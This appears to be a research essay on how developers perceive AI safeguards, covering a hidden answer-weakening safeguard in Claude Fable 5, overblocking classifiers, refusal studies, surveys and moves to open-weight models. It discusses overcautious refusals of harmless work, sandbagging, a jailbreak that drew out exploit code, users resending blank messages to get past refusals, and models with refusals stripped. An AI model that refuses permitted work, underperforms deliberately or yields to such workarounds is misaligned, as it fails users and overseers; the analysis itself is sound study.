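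Hidden changes also undermine tests of the model. If Fable 5 does badly on a benchmark that involves training a small language model, the cause might be limited ability or the safeguard. Safety researchers also study whether models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform while appearing to help. A hidden safeguard produces the same outward behaviour, so an outside researcher could easily blame the model for something its provider did.

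Weakening a model this way can also have side effects. In the revised system card, Anthropic says that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, and it reports measurements of the model's apparent distress alongside them. The released version did not increase those measurements compared with the model without the safeguard. Anthropic evidently tested for the problem, which users could not have done.

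The essay's author also asked Fable 5 for its opinion. The model searched the web for articles about the controversy, then wrote an eloquent criticism of silent degradation. People can judge the argument on its merits, but it is not evidence about whether the safeguard was acting on anyone's requests.

### How likely a bad answer was to be deliberate

The figure of 0.03% of traffic should have reassured most users. Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers disappoint the user, and that every answer the safeguard weakens does too. Out of 10,000 requests, the safeguard alters 3 answers, and about 500 of the other 9,997 disappoint for ordinary reasons. The chance that a randomly chosen disappointing answer was deliberately weakened is therefore 3 in 503, or about 0.6%.

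A disappointing answer is much more likely to be deliberate at the organisations where Anthropic expected the altered requests to be concentrated. Suppose that these are exactly 0.1% of all organisations, that every altered request comes from them, and that they are of average size, so they send 0.1% of the traffic. Out of a million requests, they send 1,000. The safeguard alters 300 requests per million, which is 30% of theirs. Of their other 700 requests, 35 get disappointing answers for ordinary reasons. So 300 of their 335 disappointing answers, or about 90%, are deliberate.

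The result depends heavily on how much traffic the affected organisations send, which cannot be calculated from the two published percentages. If these organisations are large customers, they would send more than their share of traffic, and the safeguard would alter a smaller part of what they send.

| Share of all traffic from affected organisations | Share of their requests altered | Chance that a disappointing answer is deliberate |
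|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.3% | 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 3% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 6% |

The other assumptions matter less. If 20% of ordinary answers disappoint instead of 5%, the chance falls from 0.6% to about 0.15% for a random user and from 90% to 68% for an affected organisation of average size. If a weakened answer disappoints only half the time, the chances are 0.3% and 81%. In both cases, the chance is still tiny for the user and large for the organisation.

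Developers could not tell which of these groups they were in. Ready wrote that the safeguard affected 0.03% of developers, but Anthropic's figure was for traffic, and developers who train models were more likely to be affected than other customers. Suppose that one organisation in 50 trains its own models, that all the affected organisations are among these, and that all organisations send about the same amount of traffic. Then one in 20 of the organisations that train models is affected. A developer at an organisation that trains models, knowing nothing else, should put the chance that a disappointing answer was deliberate at about 23%. The true chance is zero for 19 of every 20 such organisations, but their developers cannot know this.

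More experience with the model might not help much. Under the same assumptions, about a third of answers would disappoint a developer at an affected organisation, compared with one in 20 elsewhere. But a developer who has just begun to use a new model for a difficult training pipeline doesn't know how often to expect failures. If the answers keep disappointing, they could reasonably suspect the safeguard, the difficulty of the work or their own instructions.

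Notices also help developers who never receive one. If Anthropic announces every fallback, a developer who gets a bad answer without a notice can rule out a fallback as the cause, provided they believe the company. Visible safeguards do interrupt more requests. If the visible classifier had to fire ten times as often as the hidden one to withstand probing, it might send 30 of 10,000 requests to Opus 4.8, 27 of them needlessly. If we generously assume that the hidden safeguard never makes a mistake, it never intervenes needlessly, but any of 503 disappointing answers might be deliberate. The 27 needless switches seem to me a smaller problem than the 503 suspect answers, since the users who are switched still get an answer from a capable model and know that they can rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

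### Accounts that got the safeguard wrong

Many developers probably learned about the safeguard from news articles and other people's posts, several of which were wrong about what it did. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) describes it as a defence against distillation. *Anthropic apologized for secretly throttling Claude Fable 5*, a post on a developers' site, does the same, but then quotes a sentence from the system card that contradicts this by contrasting the hidden safeguard with Anthropic's visible measures against "distillation attempts".

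The mistake is understandable, because both measures were partly about competitors who build their own models, but they cover different behaviour. Someone can copy Claude's answers in bulk to train a model without ever asking for help with training infrastructure, and vice versa. A developer who believed the distillation version could have wrongly thought that the safeguard didn't affect them.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers found Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model, and that Anthropic had not disclosed this in its documentation. Both details are wrong. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 still answered the requests, but in a weakened form, and people knew about this because the system card described it. A developer who believed the first error and checked the logs for another model's name would have found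 only Fable 5, and could have wrongly concluded that nobody had tampered with the answer.

Constellation Research linked the backlash to the downgrades for cybersecurity and other sensitive topics and reported that Anthropic would make the switch visible, but those downgrades had been visible from the first day. After the reversal, all four safeguards worked the same way, which probably made it harder for later writers to remember that one had been different.

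On 27 November, more than five months after the policy was reversed, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* still reported the hidden safeguard as if it were in force, citing the system card of 9 June. A developer who read that article and then got a poor answer about a training pipeline would have had a recent, documented explanation that was false, though it would have been correct in the second week of June.

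### More false positives, then fewer

Goldman reports that when Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. At least one soon occurred. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was using Fable 5 to check some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and when they asked it to try to correct the errors, the system switched to Opus 4.8. The commenter said that the quality of the work was high and that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. The switch may have made very little difference to this person, but their experience suggests that a hidden one would be hard to recognise.

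The visible safeguards had been too strict from the beginning, as both Anthropic's critics and one of its own researchers said. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised Fable 5 at its release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Fable 5's restrictions became stricter for programmers in July. The export controls had followed a report by Amazon researchers on a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. According to Poireault, the company admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". A developer who complained in July that safety measures had made Fable 5 more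 restrictive than it was in June was therefore right.

The safeguards were broadest in biology. Overblocking there became a running joke, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. One person remarked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for which requests the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and prepared new training examples. People could ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

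The figure means about 15 fallbacks remain for every 100 there were before. It does not measure how many of those 15 are mistakes. Unless the new classifier misses many requests it should catch, the other 85 were requests that Anthropic no longer sees a reason to block.

Biologists gained less from the change than patients and students did. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. It said harmless requests can be hard to separate from dangerous ones, citing vaccines as an example, because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

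Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that some users could then expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. By that time, interruptions had begun to affect where developers sent their work. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different providers' models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The 85% and 60% figures cover biology and cybersecurity, so they don't show how often the classifier for frontier AI development stops someone like Ready, who only wants to improve the search function in a travel app.

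## Experiments on how people react to refusals

Joseph Perla's customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interruptions. An interruption can annoy people because they lose an answer, dislike how the refusal was worded, or don't know why it happened. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by comparing different replies to the same kind of request. Most of their participants were members of the public, and most of the requests were unrelated to programming.

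### Flat refusals and vague answers

In 2024, Wester and colleagues ran an early experiment on how people react to refusals, with about 105 participants. According to a summary in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that included information or a suggestion.

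Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of those styles for a larger experiment. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid research platform. Each participant asked a chatbot eight questions, four for an innocent reason and four for a harmful one. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions while playing either an IT specialist protecting an employer or an attacker trying to get past the defences. Participants then read a prepared answer to each question and rated it on seven-point scales.

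Half of the answers complied fully. The others were flat refusals, refusals with a reason, refusals with a safer suggestion, or what the researchers call partial compliance. A partially compliant answer gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on, without mentioning the omission. The table gives the average ratings that their regression implies.

| Answer | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
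|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a safer suggestion | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent and somewhat less unsatisfactory. But people clearly preferred the vague answer to any refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer as a model for safety measures.

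That recommendation looks doubtful for developers. The participants did not have to use the answers, and they rated them without being told that the vagueness was deliberate. They rated the vague answer about as transparent as a refusal with a reason, although it hid that the chatbot was withholding something. A developer who tried to secure a real network with such an answer would soon find that important details were missing, and could reasonably conclude that the model had become less capable. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 worked similarly, and people became angry about it because they had read that it existed.

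Most developers who meet a refusal presumably have a harmless purpose, so the participants with innocent purposes are the more relevant ones. Zheng and colleagues' regression has a separate term for whether the answer suited the participant's purpose. When we include it, participants with innocent purposes rated a flat refusal about 0.7 points less satisfactory than participants with harmful purposes did. The gap was about 0.6 points for a refusal that gave a reason, and it disappeared for partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues leave out this term when they conclude that participants with harmful purposes reacted worse to refusals. The participants were only playing a part, and someone with real work to finish might mind being wrongly refused considerably more.

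### Refusals in Arena votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so their votes show how people react to refusals when they presumably want an answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons in which a visitor asked one question and saw two models' answers. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier, which correctly labelled 88% of the answers he had set aside for testing. The classifier separated "ethical" refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from "technical" ones, which cite a missing ability or missing information, such as the current price of gold.

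Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Technical refusals won 13% of their comparisons against ordinary answers, and ethical refusals won 4%. Many of the remaining votes were ties.

Pasch suggests that people dislike ethical refusals more because they feel the model is judging them. The votes can't establish this, because the two types of refusal follow different questions. When one model can't look up the price of gold, its rival probably can't either, and the visitor may find both answers useless. But a rival may well write the violent story that the first model declined to write.

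Another of Pasch's results suggests that voters object less to a moral comment than to not getting an answer. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still did the task won 38% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary answers. Voters were also more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

### What the wording tells a user

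Two refusals that withhold the same answer can give the user very different ideas about why the model refused. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requests that a model is unable to carry out from requests that it should not carry out. The sentence "I can't help with that" blurs this distinction because it expresses inability even when the model would be able to help.

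*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the wording of refusals in more detail. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had another language model label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against 100 that people had agreed on. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing any of what the user had asked. The researchers sorted these refusals by the reason given. The request seems to be at fault when the reason is ethical, the provider's rules when the reason is policy, and the model when it claims to be unable to help.

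The table applies Li and colleagues' four categories to a developer who asks for a function that counts failed logins. The shares are also from their paper, but the replies and the developer's conclusions are illustrations, since the researchers did not test how users react.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Possible reply | What the developer might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | This could help someone guess passwords | The model is overcautious and has misread the task |
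| None | 23% | I can't help with that | Almost anything, including a filter, a weaker model or a flagged account |
| Policy | 6% | My guidelines don't allow this | The provider has restricted the model |
| Inability | 1% | I have no way of reading login records | The model has lost an ability it used to have |

A refusal that gives no reason leaves the user to guess one. People who already suspect the provider of saving money or tightening its filters can take the same refusal as confirmation of either suspicion. If the refusal gives an ethical reason, the developer can at least dispute it, for example by explaining that the function is for the website's own security reports.

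Older models were the most likely to refuse without giving a reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, apologies fell from more than 90% of refusals by models released in early 2024 to at most 4% by early 2026. Someone who switched from an older model to a newer one could therefore find the newer one harsher, even if it refused no more often.

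These percentages come from requests that were meant to be harmful, so ethical reasons were usually appropriate. The mix of reasons could be different for harmless requests refused by mistake. A stated reason can also be wrong. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused to copy texts for being too long but copied longer ones. In another 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter returned an error and the model wrote nothing, which they note is in some ways the barest refusal possible.

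### Whether a reason or a notice helps

If people invent reasons for unexplained refusals, providers might prevent some folk theories by explaining each refusal. Nahar and colleagues tested part of this idea in February 2026 with 599 people in the United States. Everyone read answers to 18 general questions about subjects such as health and law, some correct and others plausible but false. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the groups with refusals saw only a statement that the system was unable to answer. The other half also saw a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

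When refusals were rare, giving the reason for a refusal raised participants' satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still low. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they could tell to some extent that the false answers were less accurate.

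Because the researchers assigned the reasons in advance, the reasons did not describe anything that had happened inside a model. These invented reasons still made people more satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation has given users a correct theory.

Participants rated the accuracy of the other answers about the same whether they had seen no refusals, two or four, and their overall opinion of the system did not clearly differ between the groups. This is some evidence against the idea that a few refusals make people think a model is generally less able. It is also some evidence against the hope that users will see refusals as a sign of care and trust the remaining answers more. But the session lasted only about 17 minutes, and the refusals were about missing information, not safety. People who believe that a company is withholding something may react differently.

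None of these experiments tested telling users that a different model had answered, or letting them appeal a refusal. The closest comparison is the FeedVis study, in which many Facebook users were annoyed to see what the filter had hidden, but most of those who replied months later were no less satisfied with the feed. However, the study concerned a news feed rather than an AI model, and it had no control group.

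Disclosure can thus draw attention to a restriction and anger people at first without reducing their satisfaction in the long run. It is less clear whether this would happen with a fallback. Many of the Facebook users discovered that the filter had spared them posts they didn't want, whereas a developer who reads a fallback notice learns that a weaker model did work they wanted the stronger one to do. The notice can't make that substitution welcome, though it does rule out some wrong explanations.

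### What people do after a refusal

Ratings and votes record what people think of a refusal, but not whether they leave or try again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using conversation logs from 15 models. An ordinary experiment would require a provider to answer risky requests that it would normally refuse. Kireyev instead used chance variation in the models' responses, since a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In one set of logs, for example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev compared conversations that began with very similar requests to estimate how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message.

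Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made people less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison would often have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early even when they get an answer. With the open-weight model Koala, people whose request the model had refused were 21 points less likely to continue than others, but once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked, the gap shrank to about 3 points and could have been chance.

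The effect of a refusal also depends on who is using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky requests. All of these estimates come from requests that a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky, on free research sites popular with enthusiasts, so we can't use them to estimate how many paying developers would leave after a refusal.

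Kireyev also had a language model classify the next message from everyone who continued. Of the non-blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak or otherwise pressured the model. After an answer, only 6.5% of the next messages were of that type.

Most people stopped after a refusal, so these results don't show that refusals triple the number of jailbreak attempts. The 3,046 who continued came from about 22,000 conversations that began with a refusal, and fewer than 3 in 100 of those conversations led directly to an attempt. In the largest set of logs, 36% to 41% of people continued after an answer. If 6.5% of them tried a jailbreak, that would also be 2 to 3 attempts per 100 conversations. This calculation is rough because the 6.5% comes from all the logs combined, but it gives no sign that refusals increased the total number of attempts. Some people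 were also using jailbreaks from the start, which may be why the model refused them.

Some users had an even simpler method, which was to send a blank message so that the model would try again. In the GPT-3.5 logs, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank. In the conversations Kireyev checked, the model often then wrote what it had just refused to write. The second attempt had come out differently by chance, but a user could easily take this for a weakness in the safety measures.

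None of these studies measured whether a refusal leads people to search for a jailbreak or install an uncensored model. Kireyev could see only the next message in the same conversation, so someone who left to find another model looks the same in his data as someone who lost interest. The experiments by Zheng et al. and Nahar et al. mainly measured what people thought of the answers and the system, not what they believed had caused a refusal. It is plausible that refusals lead people to form folk theories and that those theories lead them to try jailbreaks, but these studies tested neither step.

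### Refusals in paid work

Developers probably dislike flat refusals too, since this dislike appears in ratings, votes and logs, but its strength is harder to predict. Nahar and colleagues paid participants the same $2.94 whether or not the system answered, whereas a developer whose coding assistant stops halfway through a task may lose an hour's work. A refusal should therefore bother developers more. But they may also be less likely to prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, because they can run the code, and wrong code that fails its tests, or passes them and breaks later, is often more trouble than an open refusal.

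Developers can also get many more refusals than the participants did. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the group with frequent refusals got four in 18 questions, and at that rate stating a reason no longer helped much. Someone who works on security software could reach that rate in a morning if a classifier keeps flagging the same file. By then they know the reason and need a way to get the work done, such as verified access or a different model.

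Some developers will get fewer refusals than ordinary users. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web interfaces of major commercial models consistently applied stricter moderation than their APIs. A developer who tries out a model on its website could therefore overestimate how often a finished product built on the API will get refusals.

Developers can also switch to another provider. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to model how refusals affect competition between proprietary and open-source models. The proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. In the paper's model of competition, making every provider follow the same moderation rules could increase the proprietary models' market share.

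These market shares were calculated, not observed from people switching. An Arena visitor can choose a different model with one click, while a developer who changes supplier may have to rewrite prompts, repeat tests and accept worse answers on everything else. Many developers would probably put up with an occasional refusal to avoid that, but one whose main work keeps setting off a filter has much more reason to switch.

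## Developer surveys on trust and the move to open models

Developers who leave a provider because of refusals have more reason to say so on a forum than those who leave to halve their bill, but a survey can reach both groups. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest such survey. Each year it asks tens of thousands of people about AI tools, but mostly about whether the tools give correct answers.

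### Trust in the answers

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). It asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of output from AI tools in their own workflow. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 33% of the 33,244 people who answered trusted it and 46% distrusted it. In 2024, 43% trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), and 31% distrusted it, according to a Stack Overflow announcement (2025).

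Distrust rose by 15 points in a year, but developers' tools had not necessarily got worse. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 79% over the same year. The new users may have been more sceptical than the early enthusiasts. About 21% of those who answered the question on use said they did not use AI tools, and almost as many people answered the question on trust as the one on use. Roughly 7,000 of the answers about trust therefore came from non-users, most of whom were probably not describing a decline in a model they had used.

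Developers can use AI tools regularly and still distrust the output. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers by the makers of Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted the output.

In 2026, Stack Overflow changed the question to "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and offered new answer options. Of the survey's 30,903 responses, 14,304 included an answer to this question.

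| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) adds up the four answers that begin with "trust" and reports an increase from 31% to 87%. The 2025 results put trust at 33%, and the two years aren't comparable. The question had changed, so a developer who somewhat distrusted AI tools in 2025, and therefore checked every function they wrote, would naturally choose the first answer in 2026 and count as trusting them. Few non-users seem to have answered the new question, which removes many of the sceptics. The tools had also changed, with daily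 use of AI agents rising from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller poll in April 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026).

Answers to a similar question about attitudes changed less. More than 70% of developers viewed AI tools favourably in 2023 and 2024, compared with 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Opinion seems to have fallen once and then stayed about the same.

Neither survey is a random sample. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they now visit the site less for simple questions, so developers who rely most on AI may be missing from the results.

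### Trust in the provider

Both of Stack Overflow's questions are about the output, not why it is bad, so developers who explain the same bad output differently could give the same answer to either one. For example, if three developers each get a function that miscounts failed logins, one might think language models simply make mistakes, another might think the provider has cut the reasoning effort, and the third might blame a safety filter.

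A 2025 question about frustrations was more relevant. Of the 31,476 people who answered, 66% reported solutions that were almost right, and 45% found debugging AI-written code more time-consuming. The list had no option for refusals or for a model that changed without notice. 11.6% wrote in another answer, so at most that share raised either complaint unprompted. The share who had experienced these problems could be much higher, since people tend to choose from the options listed.

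In the same survey, 28,930 people answered questions about AI agents. Of these, 87% were concerned about accuracy, 81% were concerned about the security and privacy of their data, and 53% said cost was a barrier. Some of the privacy concern probably reflects distrust of providers, but a developer might equally fear that an agent will post a password publicly. None of these questions mentioned a provider's safety measures, so the surveys don't show whether suspicion of restrictions has damaged developers' trust in safety.

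In the 2026 survey, about as many developers used Anthropic's models as OpenAI's, and slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's. Claude Code was the most popular coding agent, at 66%. The faults of spring 2026 had evidently not driven many developers away, although some may have answered before the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 became known. These figures are only an indirect sign of how much the disputes with Anthropic mattered, because people can distrust a company and keep using its product if it is the best available.

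### Why companies adopt open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They found that "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance" were driving adoption, and that American developers offered no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

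Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports what the committees learned from three companies through documents or written answers and briefings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

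The chairs wanted to warn Congress about these models, so they had little incentive to say that companies choose them for good business reasons. But they had also expected this finding. They had already suggested capability, lower cost and customisation as possible motives in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). A company under investigation by Congress would also be unlikely to volunteer that it preferred a Chinese model because it refuses less.

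Companies outside the investigation give similar reasons. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Uber spent its annual AI budget in the first three months of 2026 and then halved the cost of an average AI session, partly by moving some tasks to open-weight models. The most expensive open-weight model it tested cost $0.30 per code review, while the leading proprietary models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Pinterest's chief executive said that open models cost the company less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models, and that they performed better for Pinterest's purposes after the company trained them on its own data.

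The legal software company Harvey had an even stronger reason to cut costs. Its spending on models had pushed its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Fortune (2026), Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen, and its technology chief likewise cited lower cost and specialisation.

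Much of this work differs from the work developers complain about on forums. Airbnb uses its model to answer guests, and Thomson Reuters uses its model to review documents. At AT&T, developers still use leading models for complex tasks such as generating code, while the company uses cheaper open models for summaries. Uber's code reviews and Cursor are exceptions, but a company can move millions of requests a day to an open model without any of its programmers giving up Claude Code.

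Uber's savings also show that employers can affect the answers developers get from a model, a factor few folk theories include. After finding that medium reasoning effort gave the best value, Uber made it the default, as Anthropic had in Claude Code in March. Some companies also use routers, programs that send simple requests to cheaper models. An employee who gets a worse answer after such a change may blame the provider for their employer's decision.

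### Ranking the reasons

None of these surveys asked developers why they change models. The ranking of reasons below is therefore a judgement based on company cases, remarks to the press and a study of one forum.

| Reason | Main evidence | Connection with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The House report; figures from Uber, Pinterest and Harvey | Indirect, if a developer thinks the model is no longer worth its price |
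| Good enough performance, often after customisation | The House report; Pinterest; Thomson Reuters | Little |
| Privacy and control of data | Forum users; academic researchers; the 2025 survey's figure for concern | Little |
| Stability | Forum users; academic researchers | Direct, if they suspect hidden changes |
| Fewer refusals | Forum users; Joseph Perla's customers | Direct |

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum where people discuss running language models on their own computers. Members wanted control, privacy and unrestricted use, and saw proprietary APIs as opaque and unreliable. Uncensored models were one of the attractions. Price also mattered. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. But members, who had already chosen to join a forum about local models, also complained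 that open models generally lagged behind proprietary ones.

Executives are biased in the other direction. They can report savings on an earnings call but may never hear that a classifier repeatedly blocked a programmer. They also often choose which model developers use. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 28% agreed that strict company rules kept them from using AI agent tools, so some developers can't act on their theories about a model.

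Publicity may explain the timing of some moves to open models better than any of these reasons. An analyst named Kharazian told IT Brew that adoption of open-weight models had spiked whenever a new Chinese model generated excitement. An October 2026 headline in The Information, *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, described a broader loss of interest, which could reflect rising prices, annoyance with restrictions, or better competitors.

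Mistaken beliefs can also keep companies from switching to open models. Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that some companies avoid open models because they underestimate how well the models perform, or because they fear that using one makes private data public. But a company can run an open model on its own servers, so the data never has to leave them. These misconceptions may therefore prevent some of the switching that folk theories about hosted models encourage.

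On this evidence, the belief that providers have "nerfed" their models probably explains only a small part of the move to open weights, at least measured by the amount of work moved. It may explain more among individual developers who run models at home. But the safety consequences don't depend entirely on the motive. A company that switches to save money also loses the provider's classifiers and account checks, though it can build its own. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of these models as showing the limits of safeguards that a model's developer controls.

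### The wish for a model that cannot change

This ranking may separate reasons that are related. A developer who wants stability is worried that a hosted model will change without notice. If that worry comes from stories about "nerfed" models, the folk theory has influenced the decision even if the developer never mentions it.

Some academic researchers openly worry about hosted models changing. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which presents a program its team built for conducting research interviews, gives three reasons for supporting self-hosted open-weight models. The first two are confidentiality and data protection law. The third is that companies update hosted models "without announcement", may add undisclosed prompts, and can withdraw a model at any time. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), which compares models for sorting political texts, also lists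 changing behaviour as a risk of hosted models, after cost and privacy. Researchers need others to be able to repeat their work, so they have good reason to want a model that stays the same even if they don't suspect the provider of anything.

The same need exists in ordinary programming. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing. The cook has to relearn the knife each time, and would be annoyed even if every change were an improvement.

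Complaints about price can also hide a belief about quality. Suppose a team pays $2.50 for a code review by a leading model and thinks the review is worth $3.00, a gain of $0.50. An open model's review costs $0.30 and seems worth $0.50, a gain of $0.20, so the team stays with the leading model. If the team then decides that the provider has "nerfed" the model and values its reviews at only $2.60, the gain falls to $0.10 and the open model becomes the better deal. The team would truthfully say it switched because the leading model was too expensive.

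Two facts weaken this reading. Developers who only want stable weights can often call a dated version of a hosted model instead of moving to open weights. And many companies that adopt open models don't run them themselves, though doing so would best protect them from hidden changes. Uber uses outside services to run its open models, and Airbnb's open models run on a service provider's infrastructure. An outside service could compress the weights or change its settings just as a proprietary provider could, so hidden changes were probably not these companies' main concern.

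Open weights don't guarantee openness to the end user either. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, people learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model only after an independent developer identified it. A programmer who left a hosted model because they suspected secret swaps and moved to Cursor could have ended up using a model whose origin the company had not disclosed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

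### A survey question about changing models

The missing question would ask about a particular decision, because people can remember one switch more reliably than they can rank their reasons in general. It could read: "Think of the last time you moved regular development work from one AI model to another. What was the main reason?" The survey would show these answers in random order:

- The new model cost less.
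- The new model did the work better.
- We could adapt the new model to our own task.
- We wanted to keep our code or data on our own machines.
- The old model refused or interrupted legitimate work.
- The old model had got worse.
- We wanted a version that could not change without our knowledge.
- My employer made the decision, and I don't know why.
- Another reason.

Researchers would ask everyone who had moved a second question: "Before you moved, did you believe the provider had changed the old model without telling users? If so, what did you think it had changed, and why?" This has to come second because it might otherwise suggest an answer to the first question. People who gave price as their reason should also be asked, since some of them may be like the team that thought its code reviews had lost value. Researchers would then ask whether the new model was hosted or open-weight, who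 ran it, and whether anyone had altered it to refuse less.

Stack Overflow's sample would be large enough to test the theory that "nerfing" drives developers to open models. If a fifth of the 14,304 people who answered the 2026 question on trust had changed models, and 5% of those had done so because of refusals, that would be about 143 people. The margin of error on the 5% would be less than one percentage point, though it would not correct for who chooses to take the survey. The theory would be hard to defend if people who suspected a hidden change were no more likely than others to choose open weights. If they were much more likely to, even among those who gave price as their main reason, the companies' accounts would be incomplete.

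## Who wants jailbreaks and uncensored models, and why

Some developers who leave a hosted model choose an uncensored one. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can weaken or remove its refusals, and more than a thousand people and groups have published models modified this way. No large survey has asked developers why they use these models. The evidence comes from counts of published models, their makers' descriptions, forum discussions, and studies of people who try to get past refusals.

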